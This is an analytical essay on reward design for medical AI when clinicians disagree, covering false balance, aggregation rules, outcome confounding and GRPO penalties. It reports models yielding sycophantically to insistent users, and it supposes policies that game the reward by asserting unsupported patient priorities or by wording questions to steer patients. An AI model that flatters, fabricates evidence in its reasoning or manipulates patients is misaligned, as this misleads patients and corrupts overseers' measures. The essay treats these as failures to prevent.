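Presenting several views can make an error look respectable. One of the situations in *VITAL* is "donating a kidney when I have only one", and Shetty and colleagues print two answers to it. The first answer mentions cultural and religious beliefs and the need to respect them. The second advises the person to seek professional medical advice and consider their own health. The first does better on their measure because it covers more perspectives, although medicine does not have several reasonable views on giving away an only kidney.

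Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. That helps with a weak minority view, but a plan like D should be left out, so clinicians must screen the list first. Even a sound list can burden someone who is ill and has just bled. The model could first ask what the patient fears most, then recommend the plan that fits and mention the others briefly. It could also give the full list to the doctor, who has to discuss the reasonable alternatives with the patient anyway. None of the health studies measured whether patients cope better with one plan or three.

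Steering carries the opposite risk, that the model tells people what they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time. Coders judged that 18.4% of the replies that changed position did so for a good reason and that 49.1% simply gave in. On 100 of the conversations, the older GPT-4o moved towards the user's view 81.4% of the time.

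They also scored each reply from 0 to 1. A reply scores above zero only if it states the limits of its view, names the opposing consideration, and either keeps its position or has at least some new reason to change it. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o 0.14. Both models did best on claims that could be checked against facts and worst on interpersonal and professional questions. If the pattern holds in medicine, patients would get the most flattery on the questions where their values matter most.

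The test was deliberately harsh, and a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so some of the changes were towards the truth. Coders also counted unclear cases as giving in, which would, if anything, make the rate of well-reasoned changes too low, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call that rate an upper limit.

A reward can separate steering from flattery by using pairs of follow-up messages. In one, the patient says that another bleed terrifies them, which is a reason to move from A to B. In the other, the patient repeats a demand to restart today without adding anything. The policy is rewarded for changing its plan after the first message and keeping it after the second. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because insistence can reveal how much something matters to the patient. In that case the model should ask, but no amount of insistence should lead it to D.

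The panel's frequencies depend on who agreed to take part. If two clinicians from a hospital that closes left atrial appendages every week joined the ten and both chose C, C's share would rise from 20% to 33% and A's would fall from 50% to 42%. The log score would reward matching the new split just as it rewarded matching the old one. Chandak and colleagues recruited their physicians mainly through academic medical centres, asked for about an hour of unpaid work, and didn't reweight the answers by specialty or region. Their figure of 43.7% for autonomy may therefore describe doctors at teaching hospitals better than it describes the profession.

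Reweighting helps if the developer knows what share of the profession works in each specialty and type of hospital. An Overton answer is less sensitive to who is on the panel, because two extra votes for C don't change which plans are reasonable. If a model does report numbers, it should say "five of the ten clinicians we asked" rather than "half of doctors", which makes a claim about doctors nobody consulted.

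## Should the reward keep the disagreement? The argument, and one case under several rewards

A developer who wants the reward to reflect all ten clinicians must still choose a rule for combining their views, and different rules favour different plans. To compare the rules, suppose each clinician rates every plan for the patient with the gut bleed, giving 1 to their favourite. These ratings are invented, but they fit the ten votes and the rankings used in the earlier Borda count.

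| Clinicians | A, restart after one week | B, restart after four weeks | C, refer for closure | D, double dose today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −5 |

The Borda count below gives a plan three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
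| Most votes | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Aggregate scoring | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| R-AIRL log-odds | 0 | −0.85 | −1.39 | no lower limit | A |
| Mean rating | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.45 | −5 | B |
| Borda count | 20 | 23 | 17 | 0 | B |
| Rating from the least satisfied group | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −5 | B |

The rules that favour A use only first choices, while those that favour B also use what clinicians think of the plans they didn't choose. Nobody rates B below 0.6, but the five clinicians who didn't choose A rate A at 0.3 or less. A policy that copied the panel's 50%, 30% and 20% split would earn a mean rating of 0.62, barely better than always choosing A. Under the last rule, a policy that could randomise would do slightly better than always choosing B. It would choose A 10% of the time, which raises the lowest group's average to 0.64.

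### What first choices leave out

A demonstration shows only which plan a clinician chose, so a developer can't learn from the ten demonstrations that B is widely acceptable. Suppose B's three supporters rated A at 0.9 instead of 0.3, and C's two supporters swapped their ratings of A and B. The mean would then be 0.91 for A and 0.62 for B, but all ten clinicians would still choose the same plans. A developer could try to infer the missing ratings from choices made for many other patients, but would have to make assumptions about the clinicians' skill and goals.

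Asking clinicians which plans are acceptable is simpler. If each clinician marked every plan they rated at 0.5 or more, B would get ten marks, A and C five each, and D none. But the result depends on the threshold clinicians use. At 0.65, A and B would tie with five each. Rankings need no threshold but don't show how far apart two plans are.

Ratings show the distances, but 0.4 on one clinician's scale may not mean the same as 0.4 on another's. If each point on the scale meant more than 1.65 times as much to A's five supporters as to the others, A would have the higher mean.

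The extra questions also take clinicians' time, because hospital records don't contain the answers. If the questions took one minute per case, ten clinicians would need nearly 1,200 hours in total for 7,000 cases, about the size of R-AIRL's medical training set. A developer could ask the questions about only a sample of cases, chosen to include some on which the panel had split. Acceptability marks are probably the most useful for the time they take, since they require three more yes-or-no answers here and also help to identify errors.

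However, none of the six rules ever favours C. Making B the single answer instead of A satisfies more clinicians, but every patient still gets the same plan.

### The argument for keeping the disagreement

The argument for a reward that keeps several plans open rests on four claims:

1. Some of the disagreement is legitimate.
2. Collapsing it into one answer harms patients whose priorities fit a minority plan.
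3. Developers can separate it from error well enough.
4. A system can use such a reward without becoming evasive or arbitrary.

A developer who rejects any of these claims has good reason to prefer one answer per case.

### Some of the disagreement is legitimate

The best reason for doubt is that much of the measured disagreement doesn't look legitimate. Occasion noise seems to explain most of pathologists' disagreement over atypia, and the HealthBench physicians disagreed no more when a question was medically uncertain. Uneven skill could explain much of the rest, so a clinician who chose B might just be weak on this kind of patient. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research showing that a doctor's performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next. They also cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variance was at the level of individual questions.

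But the claim is only that some disagreement is legitimate. The gut-bleed case supports this without statistics, because the evidence doesn't settle when to restart the drug and the choice depends partly on how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed.

Courts have accepted that such cases exist. Pennsylvania's "two schools of thought" doctrine can protect a doctor who used one of two accepted treatments. According to *Gala v. Hamilton*, this is because jurors with little medical knowledge shouldn't have to choose between them.

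Research on other kinds of labelling also counts against treating disagreement as error by default. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated chatbot answers. They disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than 25% of those disagreements to pure error. The datasets didn't cover clinical decisions, so the figures can't show how much of clinicians' disagreement is legitimate.

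### Collapsing it harms some patients

If patients' priorities vary in the same proportions as the clinicians' ratings, the average value would be 0.61 if everyone got A, 0.74 if everyone got B, and 1 if each patient got the plan that fits them best. If everyone got A, patients who agree with C's supporters would lose the most, because A is worth only 0.1 to them.

Real patients and doctors sometimes disagree about treatment. Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, studied people with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch centres. Patients received a summary of their options, and many used an online guide at home before deciding. Of the 59 patients who stated a preference, 37% wanted a different treatment from the one their oncologist had favoured.

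| Treatment the patient preferred | Patients | Oncologist preferred something else |
|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX, the more intensive chemotherapy | 27 | 7% |
| Nab-paclitaxel with gemcitabine | 22 | 50% |
| Supportive care without chemotherapy | 10 | 90% |

Only 44% of the patients who preferred supportive care received it, whereas every patient whose clinician preferred it did. The numbers are small, and the oncologists may have reported what they would advise for someone who wanted active treatment. Some patients may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, a reward based on the oncologists' most common choice would have been bad for the patients who preferred supportive care.

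A developer can't correct for this by making the model generally more cautious or more aggressive. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies and found that patients were often willing to accept more risk than physicians. In a Canadian study of rectal cancer by Kennedy and colleagues, patients wanted less treatment than physicians did. They would accept a 20% risk of local regrowth to avoid major surgery, compared with 5% for physicians. But patients wanted more treatment than physicians in a Dutch study of endometrial cancer by Kunneman and colleagues, where they would skip extra radiotherapy only if the risk of recurrence was at most 2%, compared with 10% for physicians.

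This evidence also makes it harder to justify preserving clinicians' votes. Doctors often misjudge what patients want, so a minority of clinicians is a poor stand-in for a minority of patients. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) reports that doctors thought 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. For people with several long-term illnesses, *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians regarding treatment* found low agreement between patients' and clinicians' priorities in three of five studies and high agreement in the other two.

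That is a good objection to matching the panel's frequencies, but it doesn't justify a single answer. The panel can supply the defensible plans and the reasons for each, and the patient can supply the priorities, so the 5:3:2 split has no role in choosing the treatment.

### Developers can separate it from error well enough

No known test reliably sorts clinicians' votes into legitimate disagreement, noise and error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check of whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or as if labellers differ in structured ways. The result can help a developer decide whether to combine the labels, model each labeller separately or model the whole distribution. But the check was demonstrated on a language dataset called VariErr, and structured differences between doctors could still come from shared bad habits.

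A developer who wants a list of plans doesn't have to explain every vote. Occasion noise distorts the vote count but doesn't make a plan indefensible. Reviewers can judge whether B is acceptable for a certain kind of patient without knowing why each supporter chose it.

The ratings also suggest how accurate the reviewers need to be. To a patient who agrees with C's supporters, C is worth 1.0 and the next best plan, B, is worth 0.7. Wrongly removing C would cost this patient 0.3. If C were secretly as dangerous as D, choosing it over B would cost 5.7. With $e$ for the probability that C is such an error, keeping it is worthwhile when

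$$0.3(1-e) > 5.7e,$$

or when $e$ is below 5%. If the possible error were milder, with a value of 0 instead of −5, the limit would be 30%. Reviewers can therefore be fairly tolerant when the worst result is a wasted appointment, but need to be strict when it could be a fatal bleed.

This assumes that reviewers can estimate the danger. Sometimes almost the whole profession has been wrong.

### Should outcomes decide instead?

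Doctors have often agreed on treatments that didn't work. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, a result known as a medical reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals in three oncology journals.

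A larger search gave a lower rate. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments, and among the 1,644 that tested established ones, the rate was 24%. Neither 24% nor 40% applies to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices that somebody already doubts.

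One of the reversals concerned long compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent leg clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and adverse events occurred in 5% of wearers and 1% of non-wearers. Before the trial, a panel would probably have accepted stockings, and a reward based on the panel's opinions would have taught a model to recommend them. It seems better to reward a model for recommending whatever helps patients.

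The objection is right about facts. If a good trial shows that a treatment doesn't work, clinicians' support for it shouldn't keep it on the list. But majority vote has the same problem at least as much, since established practices are usually the ones that most doctors follow. A reward that kept the views of doctors who doubted the stockings would have had a better chance of including the right answer.

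Trials also can't settle every choice, even when they measure the outcomes perfectly. Suppose that switching from one plan to another lowers the risk of outcome $j$ by $\Delta_j$ (a negative number if the risk rises), and that $w_j$ is how bad the outcome is. Switching is better when

$$\sum_j w_j \Delta_j > 0.$$

If switching raises no risk and lowers at least one, it is better whatever positive weights the patient gives the risks. Abandoning the stockings came close to this, because it avoided harm without a measurable increase in clots. In the pooled trials, however, closure reduced some bleeding but led to more clots, so even if the risks were known exactly, it would be better for some patients and worse for others.

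Trial results can also be factually wrong. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review of 158 intensive-care practices. Researchers had tried to reproduce the results for only 66, and more than half of those attempts produced findings inconsistent with the original. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* found 19 single-hospital trials in which a treatment reduced deaths among critically ill adults. Larger trials rarely confirmed the benefit, yet guideline recommendations based on the original trials typically stayed unchanged for a decade. A reward tied to the newest trial could likewise favor a treatment whose benefit later trials don't confirm.

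Where no trial exists, a developer might use outcomes from hospital records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how badly this can go. Using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, Rhee trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs and rewarded them for patients' condition three months later. The scale ran from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and the main part of the reward was

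$$-\frac{\text{score}}{6} - 0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{death}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{score} \le 1}.$$

With an added penalty for early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101 ($p = 0.0002$). But sicker patients received different treatment and had worse outcomes, so the reward partly measured how ill patients were on arrival. Rhee trained another model to predict the outcome from information available before treatment, which explained 70% of the variation in outcome. After Rhee subtracted the predictions for both the outcome and early deterioration, the apparent gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant ($p = 0.291$).

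By Rhee's estimates, the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that can't explain a fall of 75%. The same correction eliminated an apparent gain in outcomes after one year. These results show that when the reward is based on outcomes, a policy can get credit for improvements that come from differences between patients. They don't rule out better drug choices.

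The formula also contains value judgements. Moving from 4 to 5 (severe disability) lowers the reward by 0.17, while moving from 5 to 6 (death) lowers it by 0.47, about 2.8 times as much. Some patients would think severe disability worse than death, and others would accept almost any disability to survive. A developer who bases the reward on outcomes has to choose between these views, even if the choice appears only as a coefficient.

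The risks that a trace cites should therefore come from trials, and trial results should rule out plans that are worse on every outcome patients care about. The choice among the remaining plans still depends on priorities.

### The system need not be evasive or arbitrary

Some patients want their clinician to decide for them. *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients* cites research in which 22% of women with breast cancer wanted to choose their own treatment, 44% wanted to decide with their clinician, and 34% wanted the clinician to be responsible for the decision. A model that always answered "it depends on your values" would not give that last group the help they want.

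*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* sensibly replies that patients who ask for a recommendation should get one. The doctor works out what the patient would choose if fully informed, checks this with the patient, and then recommends a plan. Almost all patients can say which outcomes matter most to them, even if they can't choose between treatments. A model could also ask about those outcomes before recommending a plan. Its recommendation wouldn't be arbitrary if patients with the same illness and priorities got the same plan.

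The model will sometimes misunderstand the answer. Suppose again that patients' priorities vary like the clinicians' ratings, and that a mistake leads to either of the other two acceptable plans with equal probability. For all three kinds of patient, those two plans are worth 0.4 on average. If the model identifies the priorities correctly with probability $q$, the average value is

$$q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.6q.$$

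When $q$ is above 57%, this exceeds the 0.74 from giving everyone B. So with these ratings, asking even moderately accurate questions is better than giving everyone the best single answer. If the patient is unconscious and nobody knows their wishes, B is a reasonable default, because every group gives it at least 0.6.

### A two-part reward

These arguments suggest a reward that firmly penalises plans all clinicians reject, but does not rank the accepted plans until the patient's priorities are known.

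| Trace | Priorities unknown | Patient fears a stroke most | Patient fears a bleed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains A, B and C and asks about priorities | 1 | – | – |
| Recommends A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Recommends B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Recommends C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Recommends D | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The reward would also check the facts and logic of each trace, so a bad argument for an accepted plan would lose marks. Unlike the colon cancer reward of Chen and colleagues, it would give full marks to any accepted plan that fits the patient's priorities, even if the plan isn't medically equivalent to the recorded one.

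Making the penalty firm is harder than writing a large negative number. Suppose GRPO samples eight traces for a patient with unknown priorities. Four ask about priorities, three recommend an accepted plan without asking, and one recommends D. After standardisation, the scores are:

| Penalty for D | Traces that ask | Traces that don't ask | Trace for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.49 | +0.23 | −2.63 |
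| −50 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

Multiplying the penalty by ten hardly changes the score for D, but it nearly removes the advantage of asking. With either penalty, GRPO reinforces traces that didn't ask, because the overdose pulls the group's average reward below theirs. A developer could avoid this by standardising the safety score separately, as GDPO does with the parts of its reward. A separate check should also block D when the model is in use, since no training penalty guarantees that a policy will never recommend it.

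### Who decides which plans are acceptable?

English and Scottish doctors already work under a similar division. In *McCulloch*, the UK Supreme Court left the list of reasonable treatments to the profession and the choice among them to the patient. The patient's family had argued that a doctor's view of what is suitable can contain a value judgement the patient may disagree with. They lost, but their argument had merit, because a clinician who leaves closure off the list as too risky has already weighed one harm against another on the patient's behalf.

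American courts have had to decide how much support a treatment needs from doctors. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* describes three standards: support from a considerable number of doctors, support from a respectable minority, and what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do. According to a county court's *Opinion and Order* (2002), Pennsylvania uses the first and requires those doctors to be recognised and respected. Two votes out of ten might or might not be a considerable number. A respectable-minority rule would be more likely to keep C, and it suits a list that patients will choose from.

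Penalising a plan only when every clinician rejects it becomes unworkable with a large panel. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of accepting D by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 18% with ten reviewers and 64% with fifty. Requiring two acceptances lowers the figure for ten reviewers to 1.6%, but could exclude a sound plan that only one specialist knows. The developer should therefore send a plan with a single supporter to a second review of the reasons, and neither reward nor penalise it in the meantime.

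Guidelines could provide a starting list, but they shouldn't be the only source. Chen and colleagues used oncologists' recorded decisions instead, because doctors often depart from guidelines for reasons specific to the patient. Guidelines also recommended the stockings. It would be safer to have clinicians from several hospitals and specialties propose the list and a body independent of the developer approve it. Each list should have a date and a rule for reopening it after a relevant trial.

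Patients should take part as well, because a panel can leave out an option that they would want. None of the ten clinicians' plans includes stopping the anticoagulant for good without closure, so a list made only from demonstrations would omit that option. The cohort studies suggest that stopping would lead to fewer bleeds but more clots, and probably more deaths. Some patients might still prefer it, and the judges in *McCulloch* said that doctors must mention the option of no treatment when it is a reasonable alternative.

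### How the design could fail

The most likely failure is that nobody asks about the patient's priorities. In *Patient preferences in geriatric wards*, 52% of 289 health workers said they did not follow patients' preferences for treatment. When asked why they didn't involve patients in decisions, 58% blamed a lack of time or resources and 40% said patients were too sick. Some staff said they followed patients' preferences without having asked about them. A model could likewise write "the patient fears a stroke most" in its trace without evidence and get full marks for A. The reward should therefore count a priority as known only if it appears in the patient's own words or in the notes.

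A policy could also learn to influence the patient's answer. Asking "Would you rather risk being paralysed by a stroke?" will make more patients seem to prefer A. This would increase the policy's reward if arguments for A tended to score higher than arguments for B, perhaps because the critic was trained on more of them. Giving each priority the same maximum reward would reduce this incentive, but not if the policy is better at arguing for A. Developers can test for this influence by giving simulated patients fixed priorities, varying the wording of the question, and checking whether the recommended plan changes.
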